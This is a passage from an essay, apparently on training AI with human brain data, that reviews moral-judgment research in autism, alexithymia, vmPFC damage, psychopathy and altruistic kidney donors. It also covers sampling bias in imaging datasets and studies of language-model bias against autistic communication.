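Whether a study finds a group difference can also depend on what it compares. Tsoi and colleagues used the same scans as Koster-Hale and colleagues, but compared physical harm, such as giving someone food poisoning, with psychological harm, such as exposing someone to a phobia. They expected the brain's responses to the two kinds of harm to differ less in autistic people, but found no reliable difference between the groups. In both groups, regions involved in thinking about minds responded more to psychological than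 to physical harm when people read what had happened to the victim. The study was small and could have missed a modest difference, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that these regions generally fail to respond to other people's minds in autism.

### Refusing dirty money

A weaker signal in the RTPJ doesn't necessarily go with more selfish behaviour. In *Right temporoparietal junction underlies avoidance of moral transgression in autism spectrum disorder*, Hu, Pereira and colleagues (2021) gave people in a scanner two kinds of choice. In one, they could pay their own money to support a good cause. In the other, they could earn money for themselves, but a bad cause would benefit too. Participants made some choices in public and others in private.

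The autistic participants were much more likely than the comparison group to turn down the ill-gotten money. Hu and colleagues fitted a model to the choices and concluded that autistic people judged the bad consequences of their actions more severely, as if they followed a rule against serving a bad cause. The researchers also found that RTPJ patterns reflected the moral context of each choice less in the autistic group.

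Anyone who treats strong moral information in the RTPJ as a sign of good moral judgment would therefore give less weight to the people who more often refused to profit from a bad cause. Refusing is not always better, since a rule against ever helping a bad cause could be too rigid if the harm were trivial and the money would do a lot of good. But Hu and colleagues found a difference in what people were willing to do, and the RTPJ signal alone would misrepresent it.

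### Care, loyalty and authority

Questionnaires allow much larger samples. *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* (Greenberg, Holt and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 307 autistic people and 415 people without autism about the concerns in moral foundations theory. Care for others was equally important to both groups. The autistic group gave less weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and tended to put fairness above care.

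Within the autistic group, people with higher affective empathy cared more about preventing harm, but cognitive empathy was not linked to this concern. This makes sense if people can struggle to guess what a friend is feeling and still care a great deal once they know. An engineer who measured concern for others by testing how well people guess what others think or feel would underestimate how much many autistic people care.

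Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) also found that autistic adults gave less weight to loyalty and similar values, and reported less envy and schadenfreude. Schadenfreude is one of the four social rewards in Byrnes's scheme. If these reports are accurate, that reward may typically be weaker in autistic people, and engineers who copied its neurotypical strength would give an AI more spite than many autistic people seem to have.

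These differences may not come from the brain's basic design. Greenberg and colleagues expected lower scores on loyalty and authority partly because autistic people tend to be more socially isolated, sometimes as a result of being excluded. Someone whom groups have treated badly has good reason to value group loyalty less. Political views, which are linked to the same three concerns, could also contribute, but the researchers didn't ask the autistic participants about them. The participants were volunteers who filled in online questionnaires and reported their own diagnoses, so they may not be typical of autistic people.

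### Alexithymia

Some differences attributed to autism may come from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. Someone with alexithymia may know that they feel upset but not whether they are sad, frightened or angry. *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments of Moral Acceptability* (Brewer, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) reports that alexithymia affects about half of autistic people and under 10% of other people. The paper cites evidence that alexithymia, not autism itself, accounts for the weaker empathy and poorer recognition of emotions seen in some autistic groups.

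Brewer and colleagues tested whether the same was true of moral judgment. They recruited 25 autistic and 22 non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia. Participants rated 100 sentences, such as "I could easily hurt you" or "I broke your phone on purpose", on how acceptable it would be to say them to someone. Later they said which emotion each sentence made them feel.

The autistic and non-autistic groups gave similar ratings on average. Among the non-autistic people, those with more alexithymia tended to give more unusual ratings (r = 0.72). They found it more acceptable to say things that cause fear, anger, sadness or disgust, and less acceptable to say things that make people happy. There was no such link among the autistic people (r = −0.05).

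This only partly supports the hypothesis, as Brewer and colleagues acknowledge. Alexithymia predicted moral judgments better than autism did, but only in people who weren't autistic. The autistic group varied less in alexithymia, which makes any correlation harder to see, but this probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the groups. The standard correction for the narrower range would lower the non-autistic group's correlation only from 0.72 to about 0.55, which is still above the autistic group's confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.35.

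Brewer and colleagues think that non-autistic people consult their feelings about a sentence, so trouble identifying those feelings affects their answers. Autistic people may rely more on social rules they have learned. In the 2023 study, however, graphic descriptions affected autistic people's punishments, which suggests that emotion influences their judgments in some settings. The two findings are compatible if an upsetting description can affect someone who doesn't stop to identify what they feel.

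In *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, Patil and Silani (2014) studied alexithymia in 331 Italian speakers without a diagnosed psychiatric illness. Participants rated how appropriate it would be to push a large person off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Those with more alexithymia tended to rate pushing as more appropriate. Patil and Silani call pushing the utilitarian choice because it saves the most lives, and their analysis linked greater acceptance of it to lower concern for the person who would be pushed.

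This was not a study of autism, and it used a single dilemma of this kind. Patil and Silani measured everything in one survey, so they can't be sure that lower concern caused the judgments. Someone who accepted the sacrifice after thinking carefully about the numbers would give the same rating.

Alexithymia and autism seem to have opposite effects on how people judge the woman with the coffee. Brewer and colleagues cite research that links alexithymia to greater tolerance of accidental harm, whereas Moran and Koster-Hale and colleagues found that autistic adults were less forgiving of accidents. Alexithymia therefore can't easily explain the accident findings. In studies that don't measure it, alexithymia may even hide part of the difference between autistic and neurotypical people, since many autistic participants will also have alexithymia.

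It also matters for recruitment. Suppose that 2% of people are autistic, and that alexithymia affects half of them and 8% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 10 would be autistic and have alexithymia, while 78 would have alexithymia without being autistic. A sample with the right number of autistic people could still include far too few people with alexithymia. Alexithymia is easy to check for, since Brewer's and Patil's teams both used a questionnaire with only 20 questions.

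### The double empathy problem

Most of this research asks how well autistic people understand others. In *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that when people with very different experiences of the world meet, each has trouble understanding the other. Milton called this the double empathy problem. Researchers tend to blame the autistic person because they treat the neurotypical way of communicating as the standard.

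Some experiments support part of this. In *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic people to move two triangles on a screen to show a mental state, such as one triangle mocking the other. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising the mental states in animations by autistic people than in those by non-autistic people.

Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, had people pass a story along chains of eight. All-autistic chains kept about as many details as all-non-autistic chains. Mixed chains lost details faster, as Milton's idea would predict. But the study had only nine chains. In a much larger follow-up, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton, Foster and colleagues tested more than 300 people and found no significant difference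 between the three kinds of chain. This counts against the claim that mixed groups communicate worse. It also counts against the older view that autistic people are simply bad at communicating, because the autistic chains again did as well as the others.

In *The double empathy problem: A derivation chain analysis and cautionary note*, Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) object that the theory is too vague to test properly. Many of the studies cited for it measure first impressions, rapport or memory for a story, none of which is the same as empathy. That objection seems right about the story chains. The triangle experiment comes closer to testing the theory, although recognising what a moving triangle is meant to express is still very different from understanding a person.

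The double empathy problem can't fully explain the findings about accidents, since the stories stated what the person knew and nobody had to read an unfamiliar face or tone of voice. The problem is more relevant to how engineers would label brain data. Suppose they show people videos of someone in distress and want a decoder to detect whether the viewer has understood what that person feels. If everyone in the videos is neurotypical, the decoder will classify autistic viewers as the ones who misunderstand, even though neurotypical viewers may do worse when the people in the videos are autistic. The engineers would need videos of both groups, and they would have to ask the people in the videos what they had been feeling, because an outside rater could make the same mistakes as the viewers.

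## What do psychopathy, brain injury and unusual altruism show?

Engineers who used RLHB might take its extra reward term from the vmPFC, which tracks how much a person values an option. Some people lose much of this region in adulthood to a tumour or a burst blood vessel. They usually keep their intelligence, memory and knowledge of social rules, but feel much less guilt, embarrassment and compassion. Their moral judgments give some idea of what the vmPFC contributes, and so of what an AI might learn from it.

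### Moral dilemmas after brain damage

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain. The comparison groups were twelve healthy people and twelve patients whose brain damage had spared the regions thought to matter most for emotion. Everyone read 50 scenarios and said whether they would take a certain action to achieve a certain result. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content, and eleven were moral dilemmas with little emotional force, such as a version of the trolley problem. The other 21 were moral dilemmas about more upsetting actions, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five others.

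The groups gave similar answers to the non-moral scenarios and the less emotional dilemmas. They also agreed about eight upsetting actions with little to justify them, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every vmPFC patient rejected all eight. The remaining 13 dilemmas were harder, such as whether to smother one's own baby to save a number of people. In all 13, a larger share of vmPFC patients than of either comparison group approved of the action.

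Across these hard dilemmas, the odds that a vmPFC patient would approve were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person and 5.4 times the odds for a patient without vmPFC damage. For example, if healthy people approved 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), vmPFC patients would approve about 54% of the time (odds of about 1.18).

Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still know that they should not harm people and that they should save as many as possible. When these rules conflict, horror at an act such as smothering a baby strongly influences most people's judgment. The patients feel little horror, so they choose the option that saves more lives. When one choice satisfies both rules, the patients answer like everyone else.

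The study had only six patients, and the differences in the two comparisons were only modestly significant (p = 0.05 and p = 0.02). But *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) cites two other studies that found the same thing. It also describes an experiment in which Moretto and colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly. Healthy people with stronger skin responses to such dilemmas were less likely to endorse the harm. The vmPFC patients endorsed it without showing this response beforehand.

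Damage to the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage were less likely than the comparison group to approve of sacrificing one person, and their skin responses showed more arousal. Patil and Silani found that people with more alexithymia tend to approve more often, like the vmPFC patients.

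In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger, so it would be wrong to conclude that the damage makes people coolly rational. However, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found that such patients judge failed attempts at harm, such as a failed poisoning, less harshly than other people do.

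### Choosing to empathise

Patients with vmPFC damage often have trouble recognising emotions in other people's faces, and their families may notice that the patients no longer seem to care how others feel. These patients may be bad at empathising, or they may not want to try. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, with 13 vmPFC patients, 13 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 healthy people.

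In each of 40 rounds, people chose between two decks and then saw a photograph of a child refugee. If they chose the first deck, they had to focus on what the child was feeling, and if they chose the second, they had to describe the child's appearance. The vmPFC patients chose the first deck 47% of the time, compared with 44% for the other patients and 37% for the healthy people. The researchers had expected the vmPFC patients to avoid it. In a second task, people could concentrate on a stranger's reaction to a picture or on their own. Both patient groups chose the stranger's reaction 33% of the time, and the healthy people chose it 31% of the time.

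These patients therefore seem about as willing as anyone else to try to empathise, at least when a laboratory task offers them the choice. But the study could reliably detect only a large difference, one in which group membership explained about a fifth of the variation in choices. Scheffer and colleagues also didn't test how well these patients could empathise.

Trying to empathise may not lead to kinder behaviour either. Scheffer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which players overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with that person. Players without vmPFC damage offered more to a partner they believed was suffering, but players with the damage didn't.

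### How researchers score psychopathy

Some neurologists call the effects of vmPFC damage "pseudopsychopathy" because the patients can seem as callous as people with psychopathy. The usual measure of psychopathy in prisons is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R). A trained assessor interviews the prisoner, reads their files and scores each of 20 items from 0 to 2, so totals run from 0 to 40. Researchers often count 30 or more as high psychopathy.

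All but two of the items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers traits such as callousness, lack of guilt and manipulativeness, while Factor 2 covers impulsiveness, irresponsibility and antisocial behaviour. Two people who both score 30 could be very different, since one might have the maximum of 16 on Factor 1 and 14 on Factor 2, while the other has 10 on Factor 1 and the maximum of 20 on Factor 2.

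The cut-off is also a convention. In a sample of 88 imprisoned men described below, 32 scored under 20, 28 scored 30 or more, and the other 28 scored in between. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites growing evidence that psychopathy consists of several dimensions on which people differ by degree. It also found that different parts of the PCL-R were linked to opposite decisions in moral dilemmas, so two people with the same total score may decide differently.

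### Do psychopathic people know what is wrong?

The psychologist James Blair argued that psychopathic people can't properly distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. *Psychopaths and blame* explains the test behind this claim. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Blair's psychopathic participants didn't reliably make this distinction. One explanation is that they don't feel for victims, so they don't see a victim's suffering as a reason not to hit even if the teacher allows it.

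But they tended to make the mistake of saying that breaking either kind of rule would be wrong whatever the authorities said. Someone who saw morality as mere convention should make the opposite mistake. A prisoner who wants to seem reformed, though, has good reason to call everything wrong.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, used a forced-choice version of the test to make this strategy less useful. They found no relationship between total psychopathy scores and performance, as Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note. This result, together with the small size of Blair's sample, is a good reason to doubt that psychopathic people in general fail to grasp the distinction.

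The evidence from dilemmas is also mixed. Some studies find that psychopathic people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, and others find no difference. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found no difference and used their conclusion as their title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. A later meta-analysis linked psychopathy only weakly to unusual moral decisions.

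The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that people with high levels of these traits differed in what they would choose to do, but not in what they judged acceptable. Koenigs and colleagues asked their vmPFC patients "Would you…?", so their results may also reflect what the patients would do more than what they think is right. Knowledge may still play some part, since *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that linked psychopathic traits both to people's own standards and to their beliefs about what society would accept.

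Young and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harm more acceptable than other offenders did, which they attributed to a weaker emotional response to the victim's suffering. So if Mira gives the woman with the coffee a 1, she may have understood the woman's mistake, or she may not care about the friend. Because the rating is the same either way, an engineer who rewarded an AI for forgiving accidents could unintentionally teach it indifference to victims.

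A decoder that could distinguish these two reasons would provide information that the rating doesn't, at least if Mira wanted to hide her indifference. But psychopathy research shows that such a decoder would be hard to build.

### The same answers from different brain activity

Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, scanned the 88 imprisoned men while they watched short scenes of one person hurting or helping another. In the first half of the experiment, the men sometimes had to say whether a scene took place indoors. In the second half, they had to say whether the action was wrong. The scenes had the same moral content in both halves, but the task required the men to judge it only in the second.

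Men with high and low psychopathy scores answered about equally well. On the question about wrongness, they were right 96% and 97% of the time. But the test was easy, so there was hardly any room for one group to do better. Each man answered only about twelve such questions and made about half a mistake on average.

Their brain activity differed more. The researchers compared each man's response to harmful scenes with his response to helpful ones. When asked about location, the high scorers had a weaker response in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), a region towards the top and side of the frontal lobe that is involved in deliberate control. When asked about wrongness, they had weaker responses in the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps direct attention to things that matter.

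Yoder and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold of p < 0.005 and did not correct for the number of voxels they tested. In a test of 20,000 voxels, about 100 would pass that threshold by chance. The researchers ignored clusters of fewer than ten voxels, which removes many of these false results but probably not all.

A second experiment from the same laboratories found a different pattern of brain responses. In *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* (Yoder, Harenski and colleagues, 2021), 107 women in prison watched similar scenes, then saw a face showing an emotion and rated whether the attacker, helper or recipient had felt that way. Psychopathy scores again had no detectable effect on the answers. This time the researchers corrected for multiple tests and found no link between psychopathy and the response in the amygdala or the anterior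 cingulate. Women with higher scores had a stronger dlPFC response to harmful scenes, whereas men with higher scores had shown a weaker one when judging location.

In both experiments, higher scores went with weaker coordination between the amygdala or the RTPJ and several other regions. This finding is more consistent, though the regions weren't always the same. The experiments also used different tasks, so we can't tell whether sex explains the difference in the dlPFC. Either way, an engineer who built a detector for callous judgment from the men's scans would have little reason to trust it on the women's.

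RLHB would have a more direct problem. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013) asked prisoners to imagine someone else in pain. Among those with high psychopathy scores, higher Factor 1 scores went with a stronger response in the ventral striatum, the other region from which engineers might take a reward. If they used that signal unchanged, an AI could get more reward for answers in which someone got hurt. Yet the highly psychopathic men in the 2015 experiment nearly always said that hurting people was wrong. The striatal signal may not mean that the prisoners enjoyed the thought of pain, since the region also responds to effort and novelty. Either way, it would be safer to train an AI on what the men said than on the striatal signal.

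### Able to empathise, but not inclined to

People can also fail to respond to someone's pain because nothing prompts them to. Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes how Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and others tested this by scanning the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and a comparison group. Participants first watched clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. They then watched the clips again, with instructions to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find which brain regions responded when they felt the touch themselves.

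During the first viewing, those regions responded less in the offenders than in the comparison group. The difference nearly disappeared when participants were told to empathise. Meffert's team concluded that psychopathy may involve a weaker inclination to empathise rather than an inability to do so.

*Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* (Keysers and Gazzola, 2014) argues that researchers should measure the ability to empathize and the inclination to do so separately, in autism as well as psychopathy. It suggests that the inclination may better predict whether someone will make a sacrifice to help others. That seems plausible, since people who need help don't usually ask strangers to imagine how they feel.

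Scheffer and colleagues point out that vmPFC damage may produce the reverse pattern, leaving people as willing to empathise as others but less skilled at it. The two conditions could then lead to similar behaviour for different reasons. Engineers would also need different remedies for an AI that misread distress and one that read it correctly but ignored it. Asking the AI to describe a victim's feelings would reveal only the misreading.

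However, the ability may not be intact in psychopathy. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls Meffert's interpretation somewhat speculative because it rests only on brain activity. A normal-looking response in the insula doesn't prove that someone shared the victim's pain. In the 2013 study that asked prisoners to imagine another person in pain, those with higher Factor 1 scores still had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula. Yoder's team found a weaker amygdala response only when the men had to judge whether the action was wrong, although that is different from trying to feel what its victim feels. The team's 2021 paper also cites evidence that psychopathic people are sometimes less accurate at working out others' emotions.

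The instructions people receive during a brain recording therefore affect what it shows. The same 18 offenders would seem to lack empathy if engineers recorded them watching freely, but nearly typical if engineers told them to empathise. Recording people under both conditions would at least show how much of a signal depends on the instruction.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

*Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (Marsh, Stoycos and colleagues, 2014) compared brain scans of 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with those of 20 people who had not donated an organ. The donors had a larger right amygdala, and later accounts of the research also report a stronger amygdala response to frightened faces. According to Georgetown University's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*, Marsh had previously found that people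 with psychopathic traits had smaller amygdalas that responded less to fear.

This suggests a range from callousness to extreme generosity, which Marsh calls the "caring continuum". But WGBH's *The Biology of Altruism* (2014) reports that most of the tests found no difference between donors and other people. The amygdala result could therefore be a chance finding. The economist Alvin Roth, who blogged about the study in *Non-directed kidney donors* (2015), was "somewhat skeptical of broad conclusions drawn on the basis of brain imaging".

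The difference is also too small to identify altruists, and a list of people who had donated a kidney to a stranger would be far more useful. In a simple comparison of 19 people with 20, a difference must be about 0.65 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were that large, the two groups' amygdala sizes would still overlap by about 75%. With that difference, if 10 people in every million would give a kidney to a stranger, engineers who recruited the tenth of the population with the largest amygdalas would get 100,000 people from each million, and fewer than three of them would be donors.

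Georgetown University's *The neuroscience behind superhuman acts of generosity* describes a later study in which researchers scanned anonymous donors' brains while they made generous or selfish choices, and concluded that donors sincerely care about the people they help. The Conversation's *Would you risk your life for a total stranger?*, written by members of the same research group, reports that donors value friends and family about as much as other people do but are more generous to strangers. The group also found signs of stronger connections between the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey, a region deep in the brain involved in caring for the young, but they say more studies need to confirm this.

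### Could an AI take donors as its model?

A donor gives away their own kidney, but an AI that served millions of strangers and valued them as highly as donors do would often be deciding how to use someone else's money or time. If Tom asks it to help plan his budget, he may not want it to give his savings away. Engineers would have to teach it the difference between making a sacrifice and imposing one, because the scans of donors don't show it.

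Generosity is also only one part of moral judgment. We can't infer much from a kidney donation about whether the donor would excuse the woman with the coffee. Donors might even blame her more than most people would, since Patil and colleagues found that people with more concern for others tended to condemn accidents slightly more. Their participants weren't recruited as donors, so this is only a guess, but engineers could ask donors directly.

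Engineers would also have to decide what to copy. Amygdala size isn't a reward signal, and a strong response to frightened faces could go with wanting to help or with wanting to get away. People admire donors for what they did, and engineers could learn from that by studying donors' choices and reasons. Whether those choices should earn donors more influence than other people is a moral question.

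### Causes, patients and prisoners

Of these studies, the ones on vmPFC patients give the best evidence about causes. The injury came before the test, and patients with damage elsewhere answered much like healthy people. So losing the vmPFC probably makes people more willing to accept certain kinds of harm. Ordinary scans can't establish this, because activity in a region might result from the judgment rather than cause it.

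Even so, brain injuries don't happen at random, and Koenigs and colleagues had no record of how their patients had judged such dilemmas before they were injured. Years of living with an injury may also change someone's views. Scheffer's vmPFC patients had lived with their injuries for 24 years on average, compared with 11 for the other patients. Both teams recruited through the University of Iowa, so some patients may have taken part in both studies.

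A region can also be necessary for a judgment without containing the values behind it. A person whose optic nerves are cut can no longer judge paintings by sight, but those nerves don't contain the person's taste in paintings. The lesion studies are therefore a reason to expect the vmPFC to matter, but they don't show that more vmPFC activity means a better answer.

Causes are harder to establish in psychopathy. Unusual brain activity might make someone callous, but years of violence, drug use or prison might also change the brain. The same problem applies to kidney donors, because researchers scanned their brains after the donors had chosen to donate. Meffert's instruction to empathise is an exception because the researchers controlled it and could see what changed.

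Prison samples also leave out psychopathic people who never break the law or never get caught. Yoder's team lost 24 of its 112 male volunteers, including six with a history of major depression or bipolar disorder. The later study excluded women with serious head injuries, recent drug use or a close relative who had been hospitalized with a psychotic disorder. In both studies, the people with low psychopathy scores were also prisoners, so the comparisons don't show how psychopathic prisoners differ from the general public. Of the 107 women, 61% had been convicted of a violent crime, but psychopathy scores did not significantly predict which women had such a conviction.

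## Who is recorded, who is left out and who may refuse?

Laboratories that scan students also screen their volunteers, much as the prison researchers did. A developer training an AI on moral judgments today would rely mostly on existing scans. The screening rules for those scans, which researchers chose for ordinary scientific reasons, would then determine whose brains the AI learned from.

### Who is in the data now

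Hopp and colleagues used ten sets of scans to build and test their decoder for moral wrongness, and two of the sets reuse people from two others. If nobody else took part twice, the ten sets cover 324 people. Of these, 221 were scanned in the United States, 73 in China and 30 in the Netherlands. The average age in each group, where known, was between 20 and 31. The summary table lists the scanner model for every group but has no column for education, income or diagnosis. Most of the groups probably consisted largely of students, given their ages and the universities that scanned them.

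Of the ten datasets, only the one Karpov and colleagues used to train language models is described as including autistic adults. All 39 people in it were right-handed native English speakers. Hopp and colleagues count 14 autistic participants, only two of them women.

The Moral Foundations MRI Collection covers 152 healthy adults, probably almost the same volunteers as in four of the decoder paper's groups, which judged the same kind of stories and add up to 151 people. If so, the collection's "multi-country" data come from two countries, and it is no broader a source than the decoder paper.

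Language datasets have similar limits. *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus* (2022) contains scans of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers listening to the same book, an unusually varied group for this field. But the English speakers were all right-handed and had no history of psychiatric or neurological illness. Around 2010, the cultural neuroscientist Joan Chiao estimated that 90% of published brain-imaging studies came from Western countries. That figure is old and counts studies rather than participants, but the datasets above don't suggest that the problem has gone away.

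### What each filter removes

Researchers often recruit only right-handed people because the brain's language areas are more predictable in them. This removes about a tenth of the population, and a larger share of autistic people, who are more often left-handed or mixed-handed. (Some scholars even count left-handedness as a form of neurodivergence, according to Phan, Middleton and colleagues, in *Bridging Neurodiversity and Open Scholarship*.)

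Excluding people who take psychoactive medication makes the signal easier to interpret, but it also removes many people with depression, ADHD or epilepsy. Those who remain from these groups tend to have milder or untreated conditions, so they may not be typical.

Head movement blurs brain scans, and researchers often discard the blurred ones. Nebel and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for motion in resting-state fMRI*, examined the effect of this on data from 173 autistic and 372 typically developing children, none of whom had an intellectual disability. A lenient rule removed 28.5% of the autistic children and 16.1% of the others, while a strict rule removed 81% and 60%. The autistic children who remained were older on average, with milder social difficulties and higher intellectual ability. Recruiting more autistic people would not be enough, because the movement rule changes which autistic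 people stay in the sample.

An MRI scanner's magnet rules out people with many kinds of metal implant, including some people with pacemakers, cochlear implants for deafness or brain electrodes for Parkinson's disease. EEG has no magnet, but standard electrodes make poor contact through thick, tightly curled hair, so laboratories that switch to EEG may lose Black volunteers instead.

The task itself can exclude people. In the scans that Karpov and colleagues used, participants read 60 stories and had only four seconds for each part of a story after its opening. Someone with dyslexia might understand the woman's mistake with the coffee and still run out of time. Many laboratories also expect fluent speech because they explain the task and check understanding aloud. This excludes people who lost their speech after a stroke and autistic people who don't speak, even if they could easily press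 a button.

Finally, volunteers have to be able to consent, which means understanding what will happen to them, what the risks are and that they can stop. Some people with intellectual disabilities can do this if researchers use plain language and take their time, but many studies don't try. In some places a guardian can consent on someone's behalf, but the guardian may agree to something the person would have refused. Phan and colleagues cite research in which relatives of autistic people saw disclosing autism as positive, while autistic people feared stigma.

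The combined effect on autism research is large. In *Selection bias on intellectual ability in autism research*, Russell and colleagues (2019) reviewed 301 studies published in leading autism journals in 2016. They estimated that 94% of the autistic participants had no intellectual disability, although about half of autistic people worldwide were thought to have one. The estimate covers all kinds of autism research, and the share may be even higher in brain imaging because participants must also lie still and follow instructions in a loud, narrow tube.

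Filters can shrink a group's share of a sample without anyone deciding to exclude it. Suppose that a tenth of volunteers belong to some group, and that four separate filters each pass 70% of its members but 90% of everyone else. About 24% of the group gets through all four, compared with 66% of the others, so the group's share falls from 10% of the volunteers to about 4% of the sample.

### Text and ratings have filters too

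Engineers could avoid scanners and keep training on text and ratings. But people who find reading and writing hard write less of that text, and most of it reflects how the majority communicates.

Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, found 61 Reddit communities for people with neurodivergent conditions and searched them for discussions of AI chatbots. Most conditions had too few posts to analyse. The researchers kept 27 communities on autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, which had produced about 55,000 posts and comments between November 2022 and January 2024. They read 1,653 of these closely.

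People used chatbots for twenty purposes, such as breaking a daunting task into steps or working out what a colleague's email meant. More recently, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 posts by autistic users and also found that many rely on ChatGPT for help with planning and organising. But some of the Reddit users complained that the answers were "very neurotypical" and needed many rounds of correction. One person with ADHD blamed the training data, saying that most of the internet reflects how the majority thinks.

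That explanation is plausible, but posts like these can't test it or show how common the complaint is. They come from people who use chatbots and like to write about them. The autism communities supplied more than 29,000 entries and the dyslexia communities 441.

In *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025) tested one model for bias more directly. They had GPT-4o write 300 short dialogues in which the second speaker replies directly or literally, as many autistic people prefer to. An autistic co-author and two autistic advisers then revised the dialogues. In one, the first speaker asks whether the other has checked if any tickets are left, hoping to hear how many, and the other just says yes. In another, someone mentions taking up photography, and the other replies that their painting phase didn't last.

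The researchers then asked GPT-4o which speaker, if either, needed to communicate better. They repeated the question with a line saying that one speaker was autistic, with an instruction to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance", and with both. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked only the direct or literal speaker.

| | Plain question | Autism mentioned | Neurodiversity instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
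| Missed a hint | 69% | 46% | 37% | 12% |
| Took a figure of speech literally | 76% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| Was blunt | 77% | 70% | 60% | 53% |

GPT-4o almost never picked the speaker who had hinted or used the figure of speech, although that person could equally have been clearer. Mentioning autism sometimes led to strange reasoning, and in several cases GPT-4o suggested that the *first* speaker might be the autistic one and would therefore need a fuller or gentler reply.

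Haroon and colleagues didn't ask people the same question, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o was harsher than a typical human rater. Many autistic people might also find the photography remark unkind. The results for hints and figures of speech are stronger evidence of bias, because those replies only took the words literally. These results matter for alignment because engineers sometimes use language models in place of human raters. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's answers to the plain question would learn to give literal replies lower scores.

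The people who build such systems may overlook what their products might teach users about how people ought to communicate. Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked on human-like AI, such as chatbots and robots, and nearly all had overlooked this.

### Can models recognise ableism?

Ableism is prejudice against disabled people, and a model that can't recognise it is unlikely to correct for it. For *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit. Nine trained annotators, at least three of them neurodivergent, judged whether the sentences were ableist, with three annotators per sentence. The four language models the researchers tested struggled to match the human labels.

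But the humans also struggled to agree with one another. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority's choice became the standard label for each sentence, so a neurodivergent annotator who noticed something the other two missed would be outvoted.

Autistic annotators wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, because they can disagree with each other. An engineer who hires only one gets that person's opinion, which other autistic people may not share. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026), two autistic adults independently labelled 100 of these sentences and disagreed about 52. They later discussed the disputed sentences and agreed on labels, which often differed from the models'.

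The same team asked ten small, openly available models to rewrite Reddit sentences in the voice of an autistic person and then a neurotypical person. Seven gave usable results. The autistic versions kept slightly less of the original wording (about 0.02 less on a scale from 0 to 1) but just as much of the meaning. One model often wrote a sensible neurotypical version and left the autistic one blank. The paper attributes this to safety training, but it didn't compare the same model before and after such training, so the cause is uncertain.

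Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. They asked 110 disabled people and GPT-4o to find, explain and correct ableist language in short stories. More than a hundred other disabled people then compared the two sets of comments and agreed with both about equally. They preferred GPT-4o's comments, which they found more consistent and easier to read, but valued the emotional depth of the human ones.

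This shows that GPT-4o could explain ableism well when asked to look for it, but not whether it avoids ableism unprompted. GPT-4o had also written the stories, which the researchers chose because people in pilot tests found ableism in them. All 110 annotators, including those with intellectual or learning disabilities, had to have a university degree and some training in diversity or disability, so few people with an intellectual disability can have taken part.

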